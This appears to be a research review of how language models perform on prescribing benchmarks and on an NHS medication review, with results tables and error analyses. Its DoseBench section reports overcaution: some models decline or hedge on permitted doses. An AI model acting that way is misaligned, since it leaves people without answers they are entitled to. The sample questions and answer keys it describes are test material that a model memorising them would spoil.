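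Each RxEval question covers one moment when a doctor prescribed. The model reads the patient's illnesses, allergies and home medicines from before admission, then a timeline of test results, scans, procedures and prescriptions up to that moment. It must then select every correct option from a list, without being told how many are correct. Each option names a drug, a dose and a route, such as by mouth or into a vein.

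The correct options are the drugs that the doctor actually prescribed, two per question on average. Most questions also have five wrong options, which the researchers produced with GPT-5 models in three steps:

1. A model writes out the chain of reasoning that leads from the patient's record to the correct drug. In the paper's example, a scan shows pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic. A penicillin allergy rules out several, and kidney failure affects the dose, which leads to levofloxacin.
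2. A model ignores or alters part of the chain and picks a drug that fits the new version. Ignoring the allergy leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate, a penicillin that doctors often use for this kind of pneumonia.
3. A model checks that the patient's record rules this drug out, and that nobody could reject it without the record. Nitrofurantoin would fail the check because it does not treat pneumonia in any patient.

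Each wrong option would therefore suit a slightly different patient, much like the changed cases in MedPIC-Bench. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

That review did not cover the correct options, and doctors' actual prescriptions are not always the best ones. Shen and colleagues had senior physicians review 2,196 treatment decisions from the same database with hindsight, and the physicians rated 5.2% as potentially harmful.

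#### A sample question

MIMIC-IV's rules forbid publishing real records, so the paper gives an invented question. A 68-year-old man with lung disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, gout and atrial fibrillation is on his third day in hospital with pneumonia. The correct answers, from nine options, are levofloxacin, allopurinol, amlodipine and the anticoagulant enoxaparin.

Enoxaparin is a questionable answer. The timeline shows that he began heparin injections on the first day, with no entry for stopping them. His INR is also 2.3, so the warfarin he took before admission is still slowing his clotting. A doctor who left out enoxaparin for these reasons would score zero under exact match.

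### RxEval results

The table shows results for 10 of the 16 models, in per cent, and for selecting each option by a coin toss:

| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42.7 | 76.5 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
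| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1 | 67.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 16.7 | 55.3 | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.8 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 36.7 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
| Coin toss | 1.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 |

The paper's abstract gives 46.1% as the best exact match, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher. The 46.1% is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest F1. The two GPT models missed about 30% of the correct drugs on average, while Gemini missed only 15% but chose more wrong ones. The researchers used GPT-5 models to write the wrong options, which may have raised or lowered the GPT scores.

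GPT-5's exact-match score was more than twice GPT-4o's, but the newer GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. GPT-4o scored about 89% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so a high exam score is a poor predictor of performance on this task.

Chen and colleagues conclude that medical training gives negligible gains, because the three medical models scored only 1.2 to 2.2 F1 points higher than their general counterparts. That conclusion understates the benefit for MedGemma-27B, which had an exact match of 16.7%, compared with 9.8% for Gemma-3-27B.

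The researchers also tested how much GPT-5 Mini relied on the patient's record. Its exact match rate fell from 42.7% to 33.2% without the profile and to 33.4% without the hospital timeline. The record helped, but the model still got a third of the questions right without knowing what had happened in hospital. Some of the options may give the answer away, as can happen in any multiple-choice test.

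### Prescriptions with many drugs

GPT-5's exact match was 69.2% on questions with one correct drug, but only 6.0% on those with seven or more. The larger number of options does not fully explain this fall. A question with one correct drug usually has six options, and the model has to judge all of them correctly. If its errors were independent, a score of 69.2% would mean that its accuracy per option was

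0.692^(1/6) ≈ 0.94

Questions with seven correct drugs usually have 12 options, and the same accuracy on each option would give an exact match about 48% of the time. Even with 23 options, the most in any question, it would give one 24% of the time. GPT-5 must therefore have judged each option less accurately when more drugs were correct.

One likely reason is that GPT-5 tends to select few options, as its low recall suggests, which works better when one drug is correct than when ten are. Gemini 3 Flash selected more options, and its score fell only from 36.7% to 20.0%. Patients who need seven new prescriptions at once are probably also sicker, with more decisions on which doctors could reasonably differ. Errors multiply in the same way across whole treatment plans for older adults, which lowers exact-match scores.

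### Late in a hospital stay

The timeline grows from an average of 7.7 entries in the first third of a stay to 30.7 in the last third. Six of the eight proprietary models had their lowest F1 in the last third. Between the first and last thirds, F1 fell by 6.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose by 0.5 for GPT-5. A long record is therefore a clear problem for some models, but not for all of the strongest ones.

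Models may also keep relying on an early assessment of the patient after the evidence has changed. Shen and colleagues report this anchoring bias in a system that stored its own theories about each patient. When they removed the stored theories, Qwen3-235B proposed at least one suitable action in 60.1% of cases, up from 52.6%. But the same change lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 67.6% to 55.5%, so stored theories do not reduce every model's performance.

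Keeping a running record of the patient's course made a large difference in a monitoring task. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), Yang, Qiu and colleagues found that a system with such a record detected 71% of multi-organ deteriorations, while single models without one detected 6% to 22%.

### Overlooked facts and faulty reasoning

Chen and colleagues divide the models' mistakes into two types. In an oversight error, the model ignores a fact stated in the record. In a reasoning error, it fails to draw the right conclusion from the facts. They give two examples of each:

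| Model | Drug it chose | Reason against it | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Enoxaparin | Recorded heparin allergy | Oversight |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% dextrose, a sugar solution | Blood glucose already high, at 151 mg/dL | Oversight |
| GPT-5.4 | Intravenous magnesium sulfate | Creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function, and the kidneys clear magnesium | Reasoning |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Intravenous labetalol, for high blood pressure | Alcohol withdrawal was causing the high blood pressure | Reasoning |

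The two types overlap. For a patient allergic to heparin, avoiding enoxaparin requires both reading the allergy list and recognizing that enoxaparin is a form of heparin. In RxEval, models give only the letters of their chosen options, so a wrong answer does not show whether the model missed a fact or identified it but failed to use it. MedPIC-Bench required explanations, and most of the wrong answers to its deactivation questions mentioned the decisive fact.

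The magnesium example is also not clear-cut. In the paper's invented sample record, the hospital gives the 68-year-old man 2 g of intravenous magnesium when his creatinine is 2.0. High creatinine calls for caution, but the decision also depends on how much magnesium is already in his blood.

#### Repeating the allergy list

The researchers tested whether models choose drugs that a patient is allergic to because they lack knowledge or because they fail to use the allergy information. They took 137 such errors by Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash and reran the prompts with the patient's allergy list repeated at the end. In 117 cases (85.4%), the model no longer chose any drug that the patient was allergic to. Most of these errors therefore came from failing to use a fact given earlier in a long prompt, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

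The 85.4% may include answers that were wrong in other ways, so it is not the share of questions the models answered correctly after the reminder. The experiment also left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it did not test whether the reminder made models reject safe drugs. A reminder may help less with reasoning errors, because a model reminded of the creatinine of 2.3 still has to conclude that the kidneys are weak and that magnesium could build up.

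### Complex regimens in intensive care

A model that writes its own drug list can't pick the correct answer from a set of options. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) tested four models on this task in autumn 2023. Clinicians wrote eight intensive-care cases, each with the patient's history, test results, home medicines and current medicines. The models saw one case with its ideal drug list as an example, then wrote a new list for each of the other seven.

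Seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed every list without knowing which model had written it. They decided whether to continue or stop each drug, guided by an answer the panel had chosen by majority vote before the test. They also reported whether each list contained anything life-threatening.

| Model | Drugs that reviewers would continue | Reviews reporting a life-threatening recommendation | Cases with at least one such report |
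|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.3% | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7% | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.0% | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 |
| Claude 2 | 54.6% | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 |

The rates of life-threatening recommendations are shares of the 49 reviews, seven for each case, not shares of the drug lists as the abstract describes them. The pharmacists often disagreed about what was life-threatening. For every GPT-3.5 list, at least one pharmacist reported a life-threatening recommendation, but most reviews of its lists reported none.

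Most of the other objections were milder. Across GPT-4's seven lists, the median reviewer found 19 drugs that could be improved on, seven that had no clear reason and one that was an outright error.

The most extreme example was a dose of 250 mL of 23.4% salt solution for a patient with high pressure inside the skull. The usual dose is 30 mL. Other errors came from poor use of the patient's record:

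- Models tended to copy the current medicines into the new list, including baclofen for a patient who had no muscle spasticity.
- GPT-3.5 recommended a large volume of fluid for a patient with sepsis who had already received it.
- GPT-4 added steroids for a patient in septic shock on one drug to raise blood pressure, but not for another patient who needed two.

The models also performed poorly at adjusting doses for kidney function. All four are three years old, so their error rates do not apply to current models.

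### More complete advice, more harmful advice

Newer models still make dangerous recommendations in intensive care. Shen and colleagues had senior physicians list the actions that would have helped and those to avoid in each of 930 half-hour periods from 94 stays. Each model then recommended up to five actions for each period, using only the patient's record up to that point.

With a basic search of the patient's record, GPT-5.4 found 39.8% of the helpful actions, and 23.4% of its recommendations were harmful, meaning that they matched actions the physicians had said to avoid. With an organised memory of the whole stay, it found 53.4% of the helpful actions, but the harmful share roughly doubled to 47.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B also found more of the helpful actions with the organised memory, but the harmful share rose from 21.6% to 30.0% for Gemini and from 9.5% to 11.7% for Qwen.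 Many of GPT-5.4's harmful recommendations involved drugs to support blood pressure, fluids and diuretics, or anticoagulants.

The physicians labelled each period after reading the whole stay, so some recommendations they counted as harmful may have seemed reasonable at the time. Even so, a system that finds more of the treatments a patient needs is not necessarily safer.

Models can also leave out too much. In *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5 write drug lists for 100 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV. They compared these with the hospital's lists by dividing the number of shared drugs by the number of different drugs in the two lists together. With a simple prompt, the score was 0.15, about what two 20-drug lists would get if they had five drugs in common. When drugs of the same class counted as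 matches, F1 was 0.61, so the model often chose the right kind of drug but not the one the hospital gave.

The researchers then built a system in which one copy of the model drafts a list and another criticises it. The system also used added drug data and safety rules. This raised the overlap to 0.31. One 71-year-old patient had heart failure, diabetes, atrial fibrillation and an eGFR of 38. The first draft listed 22 drugs, including metformin and ketorolac, a painkiller that can harm weak kidneys. After criticism, the final list had nine drugs, including seven of the eight that the hospital gave.

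Jiang and colleagues also examined the 23 stays with the lowest overlap. In eight of them, the critic flagged a risk of harm to the kidneys or liver, and the drafting model removed the whole class of drugs instead of lowering the dose. The critic also scores how well a list covers the patient's illnesses, but it did not penalise the lost treatment in these cases because each list had the highest possible safety score.

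## Can models plan for several diseases when some facts are missing?

A treatment plan for a patient with several diseases should name the drugs to give, the drugs to avoid, the drugs that need extra care and a substitute for anything it rules out. In a test from August 2026, the best language model got the whole plan right for 38% of patients when given all their details. In a second test, which revealed some facts only in response to its questions, the same model got 8% right. Very few of its plans in either test contained an unsafe drug, so most of its failures were in other parts of the plan.

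### Complete cases

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*, wrote 201 cases of older adults with several diseases. They took the patient facts and the right answers from guidelines, including the Beers and STOPP/START criteria, and used language models only to vary the wording. Each model received the patient's full profile and a list of candidate drugs. Its plan had to contain:

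- the drugs to recommend
- the drugs to avoid
- the cautions that apply, such as blood tests, a lower dose or a time limit
- a safer alternative to any drug it excluded
- the evidence for each claim

A plan counted as a strict success only if every part was right and it contained no unsafe recommendation. The table shows results for five of the models, in per cent. The score for drugs to avoid is recall, because missing one is the most dangerous error. The other three parts have F1 scores, which also fall when a model adds something unnecessary.

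| Model | Whole plan right | Recommend (F1) | Avoid (recall) | Caution (F1) | Alternative (F1) | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 63.7 | 99.0 | 70.7 | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 88.6 | 98.0 | 46.8 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.9 | 85.4 | 95.5 | 43.8 | 53.7 | 3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.0 | 60.4 | 92.5 | 57.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

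#### Safe but incomplete

The three strongest models could answer incorrectly for most patients and still recommend almost nothing unsafe, because they listed nearly every drug the patient should avoid. Their errors were mostly in cautions, alternatives and the choice of drug. Claude Opus 4.6 usually recommended the right drug but often got the cautions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on cautions but worse on recommendations.

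The word "unsafe" also has a narrow meaning here. For MedGemma-27B and two other open models, the share of unsafe plans exactly equals the share of drugs to avoid that they missed, so a missing caution apparently does not make a plan unsafe. A model might give the 79-year-old woman in the earlier example an antibiotic that interacts with her warfarin, but leave out the extra INR tests. If the answer key listed those tests as a caution, the plan would fail but could still count as safe, even though the omission could lead to a serious bleed.

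A second score in the same test gives partial credit:

score = 25 × avoid + 20 × recommend + 15 × caution + 15 × alternative + 15 × evidence + 10 × (1 − unsafe)

The first four terms are recall, "evidence" is the share of plans whose evidence passes a check, and "unsafe" is the share of unsafe plans. A model that listed every drug to avoid, gave valid evidence and recommended nothing would get a partial score of 50 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro's partial score was 82.6, more than twice its strict success rate. The partial score better shows how much of a plan a doctor would need to correct, while the strict score better shows how often a doctor could use the plan unchanged.

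### When the model has to ask

Patients often leave out facts that matter. If the 79-year-old woman asked a chatbot what to take for her urinary infection and did not mention warfarin, ciprofloxacin would look safer than it is. Even a chatbot with complete drug knowledge could not detect the interaction from her message alone, so it would have to ask what else she takes.

GeriMedBench, which Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, tests this in 76 cases. The model is first given the patient's problem, some of the diseases and drugs, and a list of candidate treatments. A program holds back facts that could change the plan. The model can ask the program up to three questions, one at a time, and the program answers only what the model asks. The model then writes a plan with the same parts as before.

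Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole plan right in six of the 76 cases (7.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 in four (5.3%) and GPT-5 in two (2.6%). These counts are too small to rank the models. Two of Gemini's plans were unsafe, and none of Claude's or GPT-5's were.

Missing facts may not explain all of the fall from 38.3% to 7.9%, because the two sets of cases also differ in other ways. The 201 complete cases are based mainly on American and European guidance, while the 76 incomplete cases are based on Korean and Japanese guidance, which the models may apply less accurately. The question-and-answer format may also cause errors. Running the same 76 cases with every fact visible would separate these causes, but the paper reports no such test.

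The benchmark also measures how often a newly revealed fact led to the right change in the plan, and the three models scored 40.5% to 43.2%. A low score can mean that a model requested the wrong information, or that it requested the right information but did not use it. The paper does not separate these two causes for these models.

### ATLAS, a system of guideline links and rules

The researchers built GeriMedBench alongside their own system, ATLAS, which produces a plan in five steps:

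1. It records the patient's diseases, current drugs, age-related risks and treatment goal. It treats anything unreported as unknown, not as absent.
2. It consults a graph, a network of links between drugs, diseases, risks, blood tests and alternatives, which the researchers drew from guidelines. It keeps the links that fit the patient, drops those that do not, and marks a link as unresolved if it depends on a missing fact.
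3. It asks about the unresolved link with the most severe risk. If several are equally severe, it picks the question that could affect the most drug decisions. After each answer, it rebuilds the patient's graph and revises the decisions that the answer affects.
4. It looks for drugs to avoid, then for cautions, then for alternatives. If a drug ends up on two lists, "avoid" overrides "caution" and "caution" overrides "recommend".
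5. It checks that every claim has evidence behind it and that no conflict remains.

The rules for these steps come from 117 practice runs on 39 separate cases. ATLAS doesn't call an outside language model while it runs, so it is closer to rule-based prescribing software than to a chatbot.

In one GeriMedBench case, another 79-year-old patient needs pain relief. The options include acetaminophen, treatment without drugs, and high-dose aspirin and other nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the group that includes ibuprofen. ATLAS first asked about kidney function and learned of a kidney risk. Its second question revealed a stomach disease that raises the risk of ulcers and bleeding. Its third, about heart failure, revealed nothing new. ATLAS then recommended acetaminophen and advised against aspirin and the other NSAIDs, which matched the answer key.

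A cautious model might have recommended acetaminophen here without asking anything, so the benchmark also checks whether the evidence in the plan matches the facts the model uncovered.

#### Results

ATLAS was also tested on 612 cases that each involved one disease (diabetes, heart failure or chronic kidney disease). The table shows how often each system got the whole answer right, in per cent:

| System | One disease, all facts (612 cases) | Several diseases, all facts (201 cases) | Several diseases, hidden facts (76 cases) |
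|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.5 | 32.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2 | 34.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.6 | 38.3 | 7.9 |
| ATLAS | 94.1 | 92.0 | 23.7 |

Gemini scored nearly as high as ATLAS on single diseases but 54 points lower on several diseases together. The language models' lower scores on several diseases may mean that combining conditions is hard for them, but the two sets also use different guidelines.

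ATLAS listed every drug that the 201 patients should avoid, but it also listed more unnecessary ones than Claude or Gemini did. Its F1 for cautions was 75.5%, well below its strict success rate of 92.0%, so the strict score appears to allow some unneeded warnings. This applies to every system in the test, but it gives the biggest advantage to systems that warn too much.

Hidden facts were hard for ATLAS too. Its questions scored 73.9% for uncovering relevant information, but it often failed to turn the answers into a correct plan. It made the right change to the plan only 44.2% of the time, barely more often than Gemini.

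#### Does ATLAS have an unfair advantage?

The answer key comes from guidelines, and ATLAS works directly from guideline rules, while Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 had to rely on what they had learned in training. Much of the 54-point gap may therefore come from ATLAS's access to the guidelines. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate this effect. A fairer test would give Gemini the same guideline content.

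The closest comparison in the paper used Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, with up to eight retrieved passages for each case. The model got none of the 201 plans fully right. But the paper gives no score for Llama without the passages, so we can't tell whether they helped.

Some evidence suggests that ATLAS needs more than its stored guidelines. When the researchers removed the step that fits the graph to the patient, strict success fell from 92.0% to 19.9% and unsafe plans rose from none to 51.7%. But removing a part that the rest of the system depends on usually does great damage, so this does not show how a language model with the same guidelines would perform.

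#### What clinicians thought

Three clinicians compared plans from ATLAS and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 40 cases, half from each multimorbidity test, without knowing which system wrote each plan. By majority vote, they preferred ATLAS in 28 cases and Gemini in five, with seven ties. On a five-point scale, ATLAS averaged 4.11 for clinical correctness and 4.35 for safety, compared with 3.77 and 4.12 for Gemini.

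The clinicians clearly preferred ATLAS, but the gap in their ratings was not large. Even on the 20 complete cases, Gemini averaged 3.97 for correctness, against 4.45 for ATLAS. Many plans that fail the strict score may therefore be reasonable but lack a detail or use a different suitable drug. Agreement among the clinicians ranged from weak to fairly good, depending on the question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect).

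The clinicians also judged one ATLAS plan and two Gemini plans potentially unsafe. The automated scoring had found no unsafe ATLAS plans in either multimorbidity test, so doctors may still find dangerous plans when automated scoring finds none.

### Stated and implied risks

Patients sometimes imply a fact instead of stating it or leaving it out altogether. For example, a patient might mention a monthly blood-clotting test without saying "I take warfarin." To recognize the risk, the model has to infer that the patient is probably taking an anticoagulant.

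*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,443 simulated consultations, with risks that were meant to be stated in some and implied in others. Each consultation ends with a choice of three drugs: one that is unrelated to the patient's problem, one that would treat it but is unsafe for this patient, and one that is suitable and safe. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Contraindications (1,063 cases) | Interactions (1,380 cases) |
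|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 42.9% | 30.4% |
| Average of all eight models | 44.2% | 28.2% |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that models struggle especially with implied risks, but they give separate scores only for contraindications and interactions, not for stated and implied risks. They interpret the lower interaction scores as difficulty with hidden or implied risks. That may be right, but a consultation can name both interacting drugs, and a contraindication can be implied. A direct test would use two versions of each consultation, with the same risk stated in one and implied in the other.

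Seven of the eight models did worse than guessing on the drug interaction questions. They probably chose the unsafe drug because it treats the patient's symptoms. A model that matches drugs to symptoms and ignores the rest of the consultation would choose it every time. However, the paper does not report how often the models chose each wrong option, and errors in the answer key could also have lowered the scores.

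The answer key may be wrong in places because a drug could count as safe if its database entry lacked the one risk used to build the case, even though it might have another risk that matters given the patient's other diseases. GPT-4 then rated the cases and helped select the final set, and the paper describes no review by doctors. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of how systems perform in late 2026.

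### Answering without enough information

Missing facts cause problems even in questions about a single common drug. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The right answer is "yes" for 74 questions, "no" for 114 and "ambiguous" for 42. The ambiguous questions usually lack a decisive fact. In one, a person asks whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen) after a first 500 mg did not work well enough. Nobody can answer safely without knowing when the person took the first dose.

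The researchers put each question to eight models five times and took the most common answer. The table shows four of them:

| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4o mini were almost equally accurate but made very different mistakes. GPT-4o mini approved nearly half of the prohibited doses. In one case, it allowed 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the daily total did not exceed 4,000 mg, even though the limit for a single dose was 1,000 mg.

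GPT-5.6 Terra had the opposite problem. It refused only 48.2% of the prohibited doses and approved 14.9%. For nearly all of the remaining 37%, it must have answered that the question was ambiguous. It also failed to approve almost half of the permitted doses. Its high score on ambiguous questions therefore comes partly from a general tendency to avoid a definite answer, similar to the unneeded warnings in the tests of patient-specific rules.

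#### A checklist and a fact sheet

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. The first was a checklist that told the model to check the strength, earlier doses, timing, 24-hour total and missing information. With it, all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses and recognised more ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4 mini approved no prohibited doses, but it became so cautious that its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, lower than the 32.2% it would have got by always answering "yes".

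The second addition was a sheet of dosing facts from the drug labels. This raised every model's accuracy, but six of the eight became worse at noticing missing information. GPT-5.4 mini recognised 33.3% of the ambiguous questions, down from 69.0%. Models given the dosing limits may be more likely to apply them even when the question lacks a necessary fact. With both additions, seven models were more accurate than with neither and seven approved fewer prohibited doses, but five recognised fewer ambiguous questions.

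DoseBench covers adult doses under US labels, and a "yes" answer means only that the dose and timing are within the limits. If the 79-year-old woman asked about taking a second ibuprofen tablet six hours after the first, without mentioning anything else, the correct DoseBench answer could be "yes". Ibuprofen would still be a poor choice for her, because it can cause bleeding when taken with warfarin and can further damage her kidneys.

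#### Newer models

More recent models also answer too readily when a message is incomplete. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50 medical conversations, each with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question.

Two independent clinicians and the author rated a sample of 50 replies. By majority vote, only 54% handled the missing information appropriately. When the four models judged the same replies, they approved 66% to 84%. A developer who relied on the models' ratings would think the models safer than the clinicians did.

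The deletions were crude, and of the 33 different shortened messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 were still answerable. But when Afrasyab counted only the 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost important information, the majority approved just 50%. The conversations covered medicine in general, so this is not an error rate for prescribing. Acting too soon was also a problem when a model reviewed real patients' medicines.

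### Questions that models do not ask

In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) give examples of questions that models fail to ask before suggesting a drug. They had language models play both doctor and patient, and had other models look for the doctor's mistakes. They then turned each mistake into a single patient message designed to provoke it again, and kept the messages on which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these messages and confirmed 211, which became the benchmark MedMistake-Bench.

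Researchers tested 12 models on a set of questions, five of which concern checks a prescriber would make before or while choosing a drug. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, raise the risk of bleeding when a patient also takes an NSAID.

| What the model should have done | Models that did it |
|---|---|
| Ask about drug allergies before suggesting an SSRI | 12 of 12 |
| Ask about NSAIDs before prescribing the SSRI escitalopram | 4 of 12 |
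| Ask about kidney and liver disease before judging doses of two epilepsy drugs | 2 of 12 |
| Warn about bleeding when a patient considering an SSRI had mentioned ibuprofen | 2 of 12 |
| Ask about over-the-counter drugs, herbal remedies and alcohol before suggesting an SSRI | 0 of 12 |

All the models covered allergies, a standard question in any consultation, but few asked about the less obvious facts that could make the drug dangerous. The patient had already supplied the fact needed for the ibuprofen warning, but ten models failed to use it, so better questions alone would not have prevented that error.

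On all 24 questions about drug interactions, GPT-5 did best with 14 right. GPT-5.2 got nine, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got two. The benchmark contains only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed, so these figures are not normal error rates, and the selection counts against those two models in particular. Both also passed the allergy question on a later attempt, so a single failure may be partly chance, or the model acting as judge may have been inconsistent.

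The format is also strict because a model gets one reply to one message, and leaving out a required step counts as a mistake. In a real conversation, the model's next reply might include a question about ibuprofen, but it would need to come before the patient acted on the first reply.

### Does asking more questions help?

Telling a model to ask more questions does not reliably improve its decisions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which models made worse diagnoses when researchers simply prompted them to ask follow-up questions.

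Yang and Wu gave three models 50 invented cases, showing each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a doctor. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had 75% of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases even when it had all the evidence.

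The study compared facts that Qwen asked for with facts picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after a fact it had asked for, compared with 57.1% after a random one. That difference was statistically uncertain, and there was less evidence that its diagnoses were correct more often. The extra fact may have made the model more likely to answer without making it more accurate.

How a system chooses its questions seems to matter. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much information each possible question would add, then asks the one that would add the most. When parts of each case were hidden, it diagnosed patients more accurately than the same kind of system that asked no questions or chose them less carefully.

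These three studies tested diagnosis, where a good question narrows down the possible diseases. For prescribing, a question is worth asking if the answer could change the drug, the dose or the monitoring, even when the diagnosis is certain.

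## What went wrong when a model reviewed real patients' medicines?

In a medication review, the reviewer checks all of a patient's medicines for problems and needed changes. The reviewer starts from a long record and has no list of options to choose from. Only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data, according to a review cited in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*.

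A team from i.AI (a UK government AI unit) and several other institutions published the NHS (National Health Service) study in December 2025. Their model flagged every patient for whom an expert clinician found a problem, but its review was fully correct for only 46.9% of patients.

### The patients and the model

The data covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Each record was a list of coded entries, including diagnoses, dated prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. The median patient had 666 entries from general practice. The data did not include doctors' free-text notes, so a record often did not show why a doctor had started or stopped a drug.

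The researchers first looked for correct answers in the patients' records, where NHS staff enter codes for what a medication review found. The codes were useless for this because medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The researchers therefore asked an experienced clinician to grade the model's output.

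From a test set of 200,000 people, the researchers chose three groups of 100:

- patients who met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are database rules for known errors, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma
- patients who met none of the indicators but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their general practitioner (GP)
- other patients who met none, half of whom the model had already flagged and half of whom it had not

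Poor or insufficient data ruled out 23 of them, which left 277. Two of the ten indicators later proved to have programming errors.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its weights are open for anyone to download, so the researchers could run it inside the secure system that held the records. It read each patient's record in date order and answered in one pass, without a drug reference, guidelines or a way to ask for more information. It had to list the patient's problems with supporting evidence, decide whether any of them needed action, and propose a specific intervention.

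### Results at three levels

The clinician saw the same record as the model, along with the model's output, and graded the output at three levels. The first was whether the model flagged a patient who had a problem. If it did, the clinician judged whether it had named all the issues correctly and, if so, whether its intervention was right.

| Clinician's verdict | Patients |
|---|---|
| Problem present, all issues and the intervention correct | 71 |
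| Problem present, all issues correct, intervention partly correct | 46 |
| Problem present, all issues correct, intervention wrong | 4 |
| Problem present, only some issues correct | 85 |
| No problem, and the model flagged none | 59 |
| No problem, but the model flagged one | 12 |

At the first level, the model was 95.7% accurate. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and raised no problem for 59 of the 71 who didn't. But it named every issue correctly for only 121 of the 206, and it proposed a fully correct intervention for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly didn't flag, 130 of the 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct. Among patients who had a problem, only 71 of 206 (34.5%) were.

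In 57 of the 85 partly correct cases, the model listed false issues alongside real ones. In the other 28, it listed only real issues but missed at least one.

#### What 100% sensitivity hides

The study counted the model as having found a patient's problem if it reported any correct issue, even if it missed a more serious one. The indicators, which are database rules that detect specific errors, allow a stricter check. The clinician confirmed the detected error in 52 patients. The model identified that error in 43 of them and missed it in nine (17%). It proposed a correct intervention for 40 of the 43, a better result than it achieved on whole reviews.

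Problems were also far more common in the sample than in the general population. To correct for this, the researchers used the third group of patients. The model flagged 46.3% of people who met no indicator, and the clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags reviewed. From these figures, the researchers estimate that 41.5% of the population has a prescribing problem that needs action. At the same rate of flagging, the model would flag nearly a million adults across the region.

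By comparison, the eight working indicators apply to about 0.14% of people at any one time, though they cover only a few kinds of error. Prescribing problems may really be as common as the review suggested, but the clinician may also have accepted minor issues as problems after reading the model's reasons for them.

### Five types of failure

The researchers identified 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

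| Type of failure | What the model did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Acted on uncertain information, or overlooked a danger | 51 |
| Protocol versus patient | Applied a standard guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 |
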